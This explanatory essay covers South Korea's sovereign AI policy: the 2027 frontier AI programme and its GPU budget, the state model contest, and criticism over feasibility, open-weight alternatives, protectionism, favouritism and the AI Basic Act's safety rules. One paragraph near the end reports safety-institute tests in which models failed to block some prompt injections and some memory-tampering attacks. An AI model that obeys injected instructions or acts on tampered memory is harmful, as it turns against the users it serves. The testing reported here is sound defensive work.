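The ministry changed its plans because of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Ryu said companies and experts the ministry consulted between April and mid-June agreed that competition had moved to a different level. They also thought a contest that divides GPUs among several teams could not close the gap, even with more GPUs. The ministry therefore designed a separate frontier AI programme that concentrates money and computing power.

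The government's share is about 4.7 trillion won, or $3.5 billion. 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, gives the main items in the September budget proposal:

- 3.85 trillion won, which other reports round to 3.9 trillion, for 10,000 GPUs of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin generation
- 800 billion won for about a trillion tokens of high-quality training data, a token being a word or part of a word
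- 25 billion won for training AI specialists

More than four-fifths of the money is for GPUs. The price of 385 million won per GPU presumably includes servers and other equipment. The programme would have ten times as many GPUs as one team in the existing project, and they would be newer. Much of the money would go to Nvidia, as with the 260,000-GPU plan.

*Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the state will invest in return for equity instead of giving grants, so that the public can share in any profits. Companies must raise matching private money. In an exchange with Bae on October 23, an opposition legislator put the whole programme at 16 trillion won, including 11 trillion won of private money.

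Bae said that day that the ministry had first considered giving the work to the existing project's two finalists. As 서 (2026) reported in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*, he explained that raising a company's support from about 1,000 GPUs to 10,000 or more could look like favouritism. The ministry therefore decided on a new tender and equity investment. Large companies and start-ups outside the current contest can apply, which in principle gives Motif and Naver Cloud another chance. Ryu wants to take the finalists' expectations into account but has not decided what advantage, if any, they should get.

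The new programme is less ambitious than its name suggests. Ryu said it was unrealistic to aim to compete equally with American companies that have enormous capital, and set the goal near the best Chinese models, including open ones, according to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*. Koreans can already download many of those models, so a Korean model of similar quality would matter less for its initial capabilities than for giving Korea control over later versions. That control requires the state or its partners to keep funding the work after the first model is finished.

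Bae argues for running both programmes because they serve different needs. He wrote in September that factories and public offices don't always need the largest model and should choose according to cost, speed, security and specialisation. The existing project is meant to supply models for that work and bring them closer to the open-weight models that people use worldwide. He wants frontier AI for cybersecurity and for problems that earlier systems couldn't solve, as Lee (2026) reported in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. Bae also fears that Korea could otherwise become subordinate to other countries, according to The Korea Herald's *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026). Lim has a similar worry about suppliers, but Bae puts more weight on the geopolitical rivalry between the United States and China.

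At the October 2 briefing, Ryu said the old project was being converted into two tracks, and reporters kept asking whether the ministry was abandoning the contest. The ministry clarified that night that it would choose two finalists, go ahead with the fourth and last phase of support, and run the frontier programme separately. The finalists can join the frontier programme or concentrate on adapting their models to particular industries.

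The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on December 2, 2026, and kept the Science Ministry's AI spending at 9.4 trillion won. 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요*, gives 4.6 trillion won for the top-tier model, slightly less than the September figure. The difference is probably due to rounding rather than a cut. The three items in the September proposal add up to 4.675 trillion won, which is 4.7 trillion when rounded and 4.6 trillion when truncated, and a legislator was already using the lower figure in October.

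With the budget approved, the ministry can invite applications. It hopes to choose where to invest as early as February and start development in March 2027. But it has not decided who will lead the work or whether to set up a special company for it. The state-owned Korea Development Bank must also review the investment first, and Ryu expects the review to take considerable time.

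## Objections that the policy is infeasible or protectionist, and Lim's replies

When the Science Ministry decided to run two programmes, critics had a new reason to ask what the first was for. Lim had left the committee by then. Most of his replies to objections come from the December 2025 interview, and only other officials have responded to several of the objections.

### Whether Korea can keep up

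Ahn Cheol-soo, an opposition lawmaker and former software entrepreneur, sponsored one of the bills that became the AI Basic Act. In July 2026 he said that Korea was so far behind the United States and China in talent and capital that competing in the same field was "realistically impossible", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Interview with Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party* (2026). The difference in spending supports his view. OpenAI's *AI in South Korea* (2025) puts the AI spending that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned for fiscal 2025 at up to $364 billion, about a hundred times the Korean state's share of the frontier AI programme. That total includes data centres for customers worldwide, so it overstates the cost of a single model, but the gap is still enormous.

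Ahn wants Korea to keep core AI skills and build its products on open-source and foreign models. He pointed out that Korea never developed its own equivalent of DOS or Windows, yet its companies built a word processor, antivirus software and the portals Naver and Daum on top of them. Some start-up founders had made much the same case in 2025. According to The Diplomat's *South Korea's Sovereign AI Gambit*, they called the race to build the biggest models a money pit and wanted to make specialised products for medicine, law and finance. They considered American models a cheap and useful tool for that work.

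Lee Seong-yeob, a professor of technology management at Korea University, doubts that anyone will use the models from the existing contest once a frontier-level Korean model exists. He expects companies and public institutions to choose the frontier model instead, as Lee (2026) reported in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. He concludes that the government might do better to concentrate its resources on frontier AI. But his reasoning also counts against a Korean frontier model, because users who always choose the stronger model will choose an American one whenever the US government allows it.

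Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs an AI policy centre at Gachon University, asked what the second programme is meant to achieve and how long it will take. He said the first one was also supposed to produce a frontier model, and that next year's frontier will be different from today's. He suggested upgrading the existing models and not paying twice for resources such as datasets. Bae, rather than Lim, replied for the government that the two programmes serve different needs. Yet the ministry's goals for them overlap, since both targets are close to the level of leading open-weight models. Choi is right to worry about duplication unless the ministry separates those goals.

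Lim raised the feasibility objection himself in December 2025, when he told AJP that people had at first asked whether Korea could really compete with big tech. He answered that the GPU plans had created confidence. More GPUs are a good reason to be more confident, but they don't show that anyone can build a competitive model with them, and Lim cited no Korean model or test result. Less than three weeks later, Ryu conceded that Korea was still behind the frontier, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Vice Minister Ryu Jemyung*.

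Confidence in the model project didn't last either. On August 31, 2026, Ha asked whether it "remains viable", according to The Korea Times. By the end of September there was so much speculation about its cancellation that Bae said on Facebook it would continue, as 정 (2026) reported in *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속된다…프런티어 AI에도 도전"*.

Lim would have better evidence today, since Motif 3 reached the world's top ten in August. That suggests a Korean start-up can get fairly close to the leaders for much less money, at least for a while. His other argument, that industrial use matters more than raw performance, is also a better reply to doubts about spending than expressing confidence. But Ahn also believes industrial use matters more, and infers that Korea can leave general-purpose models to others.

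### Foreign open-weight models as a substitute

Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research organisation, made the case for relying on open models in an early 2026 column for 헤럴드경제, a Korean business daily. Koreans can run an open model on their own machines without sending any data to its developer or the developer's country, which Hickok thinks "mostly negates" the national security argument. She put the best open models about a year behind the best closed ones and expected the gap to narrow. She suggested that Korea could build a small Korean-language model to complement open models and spend the rest of the money on energy-efficient computing and better methods of testing AI.

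She wrongly converted the 200 billion won in public money for the contest's winner into $73.5 billion, when it is about $150 million. The mistake makes the Korean project look far more expensive than it is, but it doesn't affect her point about security.

An open-weight model does remove several of the risks Lim described:

| Risk | Foreign open-weight model run in Korea | Model trained from scratch in Korea |
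|---|---|---|
| The supplier or its government cuts off access | The downloaded version keeps working | The model keeps working |
| The supplier raises its price | No effect on the downloaded version | No effect, but Korea pays for development |
| Sensitive data leaves the country | The data can stay in Korea | The data can stay in Korea |
| The developer stops publishing new versions | Koreans have to improve the old one | Koreans decide, if someone keeps paying |
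| Training has left hidden flaws or biases | Hard to check if the developer keeps the training data secret | Easier to check, because Koreans chose the data |
| The United States blocks GPU exports | Existing GPUs keep running the model | The same, but training better models becomes much harder |

The Korean model has a clear advantage only on future versions and on hidden flaws. Both matter a great deal in a weapons system and much less in software that summarises restaurant reviews. In line with this distinction, Im Jin wants Korea to secure control in core areas such as defence and finance. OpenAI recommends a similar division, with sovereign AI for national security and partnerships with frontier developers for businesses that need the latest technology. OpenAI is one of those developers, so it would profit from the arrangement.

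President Lee had answered an easier version of the objection in June 2025, before Lim took office. He said that calling sovereign AI a waste because ChatGPT exists was like telling Koreans not to farm because Vietnam has plenty of rice, according to Financial News' *Is it like saying we shouldn't farm because Vietnam has rice?* (2025). The comparison works for ChatGPT, because its users depend on OpenAI's servers every day, much as a country that relies on imported rice needs new shipments every year. It works less well for open-weight models, because running a model doesn't use it up. An open-weight model is more like seed that a farmer can replant forever, though the breeder may not sell the next, better variety. Rice is also an awkward example for a government that denies being protectionist, since Korea has long shielded its rice farmers from cheaper imports.

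On August 31, 2026, Ha addressed the harder version of the objection, that foreign open models are enough. He granted that anyone who believes this will see no need for a Korean frontier model, according to 최 and 안 (2026), in *하정우 "프론티어 AI, 우리 스스로 만들어야⋯독파모 방식도 재검토"*. He answered that unequal access to intelligence leads to gaps in almost every industry, and he expected more export controls as models like Mythos get better at hacking. He concluded that Korea has to be able to build a competitive model for when it can't get the strongest ones.

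This is a good reason to want something better than the open models, but a weaker reason for the frontier AI programme, which aims only to come close to the best Chinese models. Koreans can already download many of those models.

Bae's argument fits the ministry's goal better. According to The Korea Times, he said in July 2026 that the United States had moved from promoting open models towards closed ones, and that China could eventually do the same. This supplies the premise that Lim's fighter-jet comparison lacked. It is still a forecast, and American policy has been mixed. Hickok noted that the US government's AI plan encouraged developers to release open models.

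Hickok mentions the view that security depends on having engineers who can build advanced models, and the ministry defended its rules on similar grounds. When it eliminated Naver Cloud, Ryu said that adopting another developer's trained parameters meant free-riding on that developer's experience. Lee Jaehui, a computer scientist at Seoul National University, thought the ministry was overdoing it. He said in The Asia Business Daily's *Independent K-Architecture Is Not Easy* that developers everywhere learn from and imitate each other, and that open models are standard. Training from scratch probably does teach engineers more than fine-tuning, but it is hard to say whether it teaches them enough to justify the cost, and the government has not published an estimate.

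### Protection from foreign competitors

Lim's reply to the charge of protectionism is that sovereign AI is not "closed or exclusive", because Korea would go on using foreign technology. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, would agree with him on the principle. They argue that almost no country can control every layer of AI, from minerals to applications, and recommend "managed interdependence", which means spreading the risk over several suppliers and partners. But they warn that sovereign AI can also become a vehicle for protectionism and wasted public investment. (Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell the foreign alternative, are donors to the Brookings Institution, which published their report.)

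The US government thinks this has already happened in Korea. Its annual report on trade barriers, published on March 31, 2026, has a new section on AI infrastructure. In it, the government objects that in May 2025 the Science Ministry let only Korean companies bid to supply GPUs and cloud services, as The Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* (2026) explains. The US government also objects to security rules that may force cloud companies to keep public-sector data on physically separate networks, and to Korea's insistence on its own encryption methods for public network equipment.

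A ministry official admitted the restriction, saying that the money came from a supplementary budget and that Korea had needed its own models and infrastructure for national security, according to The Asia Business Daily's *What the US Overlooks While Criticizing Korea's Digital Barriers* (2026). World trade rules on public procurement allow exceptions for security, but the same budget was also meant to stimulate the Korean AI industry, which is the usual aim of protectionism. The decision wasn't Lim's, since it came four months before he joined the committee.

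The restriction was not general, however. The ministry chose Amazon Web Services to supply GPUs for a 2025 research project, as The Asia Business Daily's *AWS to Supply GPUs for Ministry of Science and ICT* reported. Its 2026 tender, worth 2.08 trillion won, was open to any operator able to provide cloud-based GPU services in Korea, according to Digital Today. Digital Today reported that Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice won and would install 9,704 GPUs. The only other applicants were KT Cloud and Coupang. None of the big American cloud companies took part, so the result can't show whether one could have won.

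Korea's dealings with American companies support Lim's claim that the policy isn't closed. American chipmakers have little reason to complain, because Korean cloud companies buy their GPUs mainly from Nvidia, even when the government keeps foreign cloud companies out. The ministry also signed a partnership with Nvidia's American rival AMD to avoid relying on a single vendor, and plans to combine AMD's chips with Korean ones. It has another partnership with OpenAI, whose data centre project Samsung and SK joined in October 2025.

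Korea is more closed to foreign developers where the state pays for models. Only Korean companies can enter the contest, and the Action Plan by Lim's committee makes the resulting models the default for national AI projects. Koreans can still buy a foreign model, but foreign developers start at a disadvantage when selling to the state. Lim's reply doesn't address this. Kim Yong-beom, President Lee's policy chief, offered a time limit instead. He said the state would carry the early risk of the free "AI for All" service and withdraw once the market could sustain itself, as 최 (2026) reported in *靑 김용범 "모두의 AI로 인공지능 주권 확보…시장 돌면 정부는 퇴장"*. That promise would mean little unless he named a date or a specific condition for withdrawal.

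The American complaint is weak evidence that Korea is unusually protectionist. According to the Canadian law professor Michael Geist, the US government doesn't distinguish real security concerns from protectionism, and its report also objects to Canada's plans for a sovereign cloud and Japan's subsidies for one. Geist (2026) counted about 50% more references to cloud services and data localisation than a year earlier. But Kim (2026), in *The United States Sets Its Sights on Korea's AI Infrastructure*, warned that Washington might open an investigation under Section 301, the law that lets it retaliate with tariffs. Korea's trade ministry has promised to keep talking.

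### Favouritism among Korean companies

Start-ups had worried about this since the summer of 2025, when President Lee put Ha, from Naver, and Bae, from LG, in charge of AI policy. The Diplomat reported that one founder predicted foreign AI companies and Korean software firms would have to band together against the government's AI.

The record since then is mixed. The ministry eliminated Naver Cloud from the model contest. But Naver was one of three companies that received 13,000 state-funded GPUs in 2025, according to the OECD's *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026), and it won again in 2026. It is also one of the few Korean companies with the data centres to host the GPUs. The ministry also picked SK Telecom for a GPU leasing project although the company lacked the government's cloud security certificate. This angered competitors that had invested heavily to get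 the certificate, according to RCR Wireless' *SK Telecom wins government AI bid in Korea*. The ministry said SK Telecom met the security standards and had the hardware ready.

At the National Assembly's audit of the ministry on October 6, 2026, the opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha said the project had achieved far too little for all its publicity. He added that some people were even calling it an "AI Daejang-dong", as 서 and 안 (2026) reported in *'AI 대장동' 우려에…배경훈 부총리 "독파모 성과 내고 있다"*. Daejang-dong is a property development that began when President Lee was mayor of Seongnam and made a few private investors very rich; Lee denies wrongdoing. Bae replied that many start-ups were taking part and that the second round had secured Korea's position as the world's number three in AI. His ministry had just eliminated Motif 3, which is probably the best evidence for that ranking.

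On October 23, Park said a company with 16 trillion won in capital could become an exclusive privilege for a particular group, and that raising the private share could put pressure on businesses to contribute. He also complained that the ministry had not handed over even the programme proposal or the draft budget it sent to the finance authorities on May 29. *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정* (서, 2026) reports Bae's reply that President Lee had not ordered the programme and that the ministry had submitted every official record, but had kept minutes of only some meetings. Park's office could read the draft budget but not have a copy, because the finance authorities objected.

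Park named no company that stood to benefit, and a new tender open to everyone is a sensible precaution. But because the minutes are missing, the ministry would struggle to disprove an accusation that it designed the programme for a particular company.

Ryu gave a better defence in January, when critics said the search for a replacement team was meant to help certain companies. He said companies must publish as open source whatever they develop with state support, so no single company owns the benefits. This is less certain to hold for the frontier programme, where the state and private investors buy shares and will want a return.

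Lim made none of these replies himself. His statement that sovereign AI isn't exclusive was about foreign products. His wish for Korean companies on the scale of OpenAI makes favouritism harder to avoid, because a government that wants one or two giants and has limited GPUs has to pick them at some point. In March he told Financial News that growing an industry ultimately means growing companies.

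### Rights, safety and the AI Basic Act

Some critics accept that Korea should be independent but ask who bears the burden. Lee Kwang-suk, a professor who writes for the weekly Hankyoreh 21, compares sovereign AI with earlier Korean campaigns for digital independence. In the 1980s, amateurs and student clubs adapted computers to the Korean alphabet and gave their programs away. In *소버린 AI 시대, 우리가 기억해야 할 것들* (2026), he argues that officials and large companies now make the decisions, while citizens serve mainly as a source of training data. He wants people to have a say in what the models are for, to consent to the use of their data, and to share in the profits. He also doubts that one national model will adequately represent dialects and minority languages within Korea.

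Lim's answer, as far as he has given one, is his call for social consensus, but the opt-out rule he expected for welfare data falls well short of the consent Lee Kwang-suk has in mind. Ha has gone further on profits, proposing in August licensing and revenue-sharing arrangements so that creators benefit when developers train on their work.

Lee Ju-hee, a member of the president's own party, raised the safety objection at the audit on October 6. She compared the ministry's 2027 budget for AI performance and infrastructure, 6.149 trillion won, with the 27.4 billion won for safety and trust, a ratio of 224 to 1 according to NewsTomato's *'AI 3강' 시험대 오른 과기부…국감서 성과·실효성 검증* (2026). GPUs cost far more than researchers, so a gap is to be expected, but safety gets only about 0.3% of the ministry's 9.4 trillion won for AI. Lee asked for 1%, which would more than triple the safety budget.

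Her colleague Kim Woo-young cited tests by Korea's AI Safety Institute in which models blocked between 53.3% and 93.9% of prompt injections, attacks that hide instructions in the text a model reads. All of the models failed at least sometimes when attackers tampered with their stored information. Bae agreed that the institute needs more staff and money, and promised a master plan for AI safety in December 2026.

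A year earlier, Lim had told AJP that leading with regulation while Korea was still short of infrastructure would put "the cart before the horse". He thought the AI Basic Act should for now support the industry and help it build infrastructure. This is a common view in Korean politics. Ahn, who disagrees with Lim about domestic models, also wants the law to lean towards promoting the industry. The committee's Action Plan lists regulatory reform among its 12 strategic fields, none of which has safety in its title.

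The Act that took effect in January 2026 does contain obligations, but they are fairly light:

- Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI or with AI in a high-impact area, and must label AI-generated content.
- High-impact areas include medical care, hiring and lending. Companies that use AI there must manage the risks, explain results as far as they can, and keep a human in charge.
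- Developers of models that took at least 10^26 computing operations to train must assess and reduce the risks and report to the ministry.
- Large foreign providers must appoint a representative in Korea.

In practice, Lim largely got the law he wanted, since the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $22,000) and the ministry said it would impose no fines for at least the first year.

The models in the state contest probably fall below the threshold for the largest models. By a rough estimate, a team with 1,000 B200 GPUs could perform 1 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 operations in six months, well under the threshold. The frontier AI programme, with ten times as many GPUs of a newer generation, could pass it within months.

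Korea is not waiting for the infrastructure before it uses AI widely, which weakens Lim's argument. The Action Plan puts AI into welfare, hospitals and the military over the same three years in which the state buys the GPUs. Much of the harm that safety rules are meant to prevent comes from using AI, and a faulty model does much the same harm to a patient whether it runs in Seoul or in Virginia.

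In September 2026 Lim told a conference that artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking, "has now become a reality", according to Financial News' *We Must Lead the Great AI Transformation in Everyday Life* (2026). Korea can be short of data centres while its people use very advanced AI, but that is an argument for regulating early. Lim used the speech to call for more young AI specialists in small businesses and the regions.
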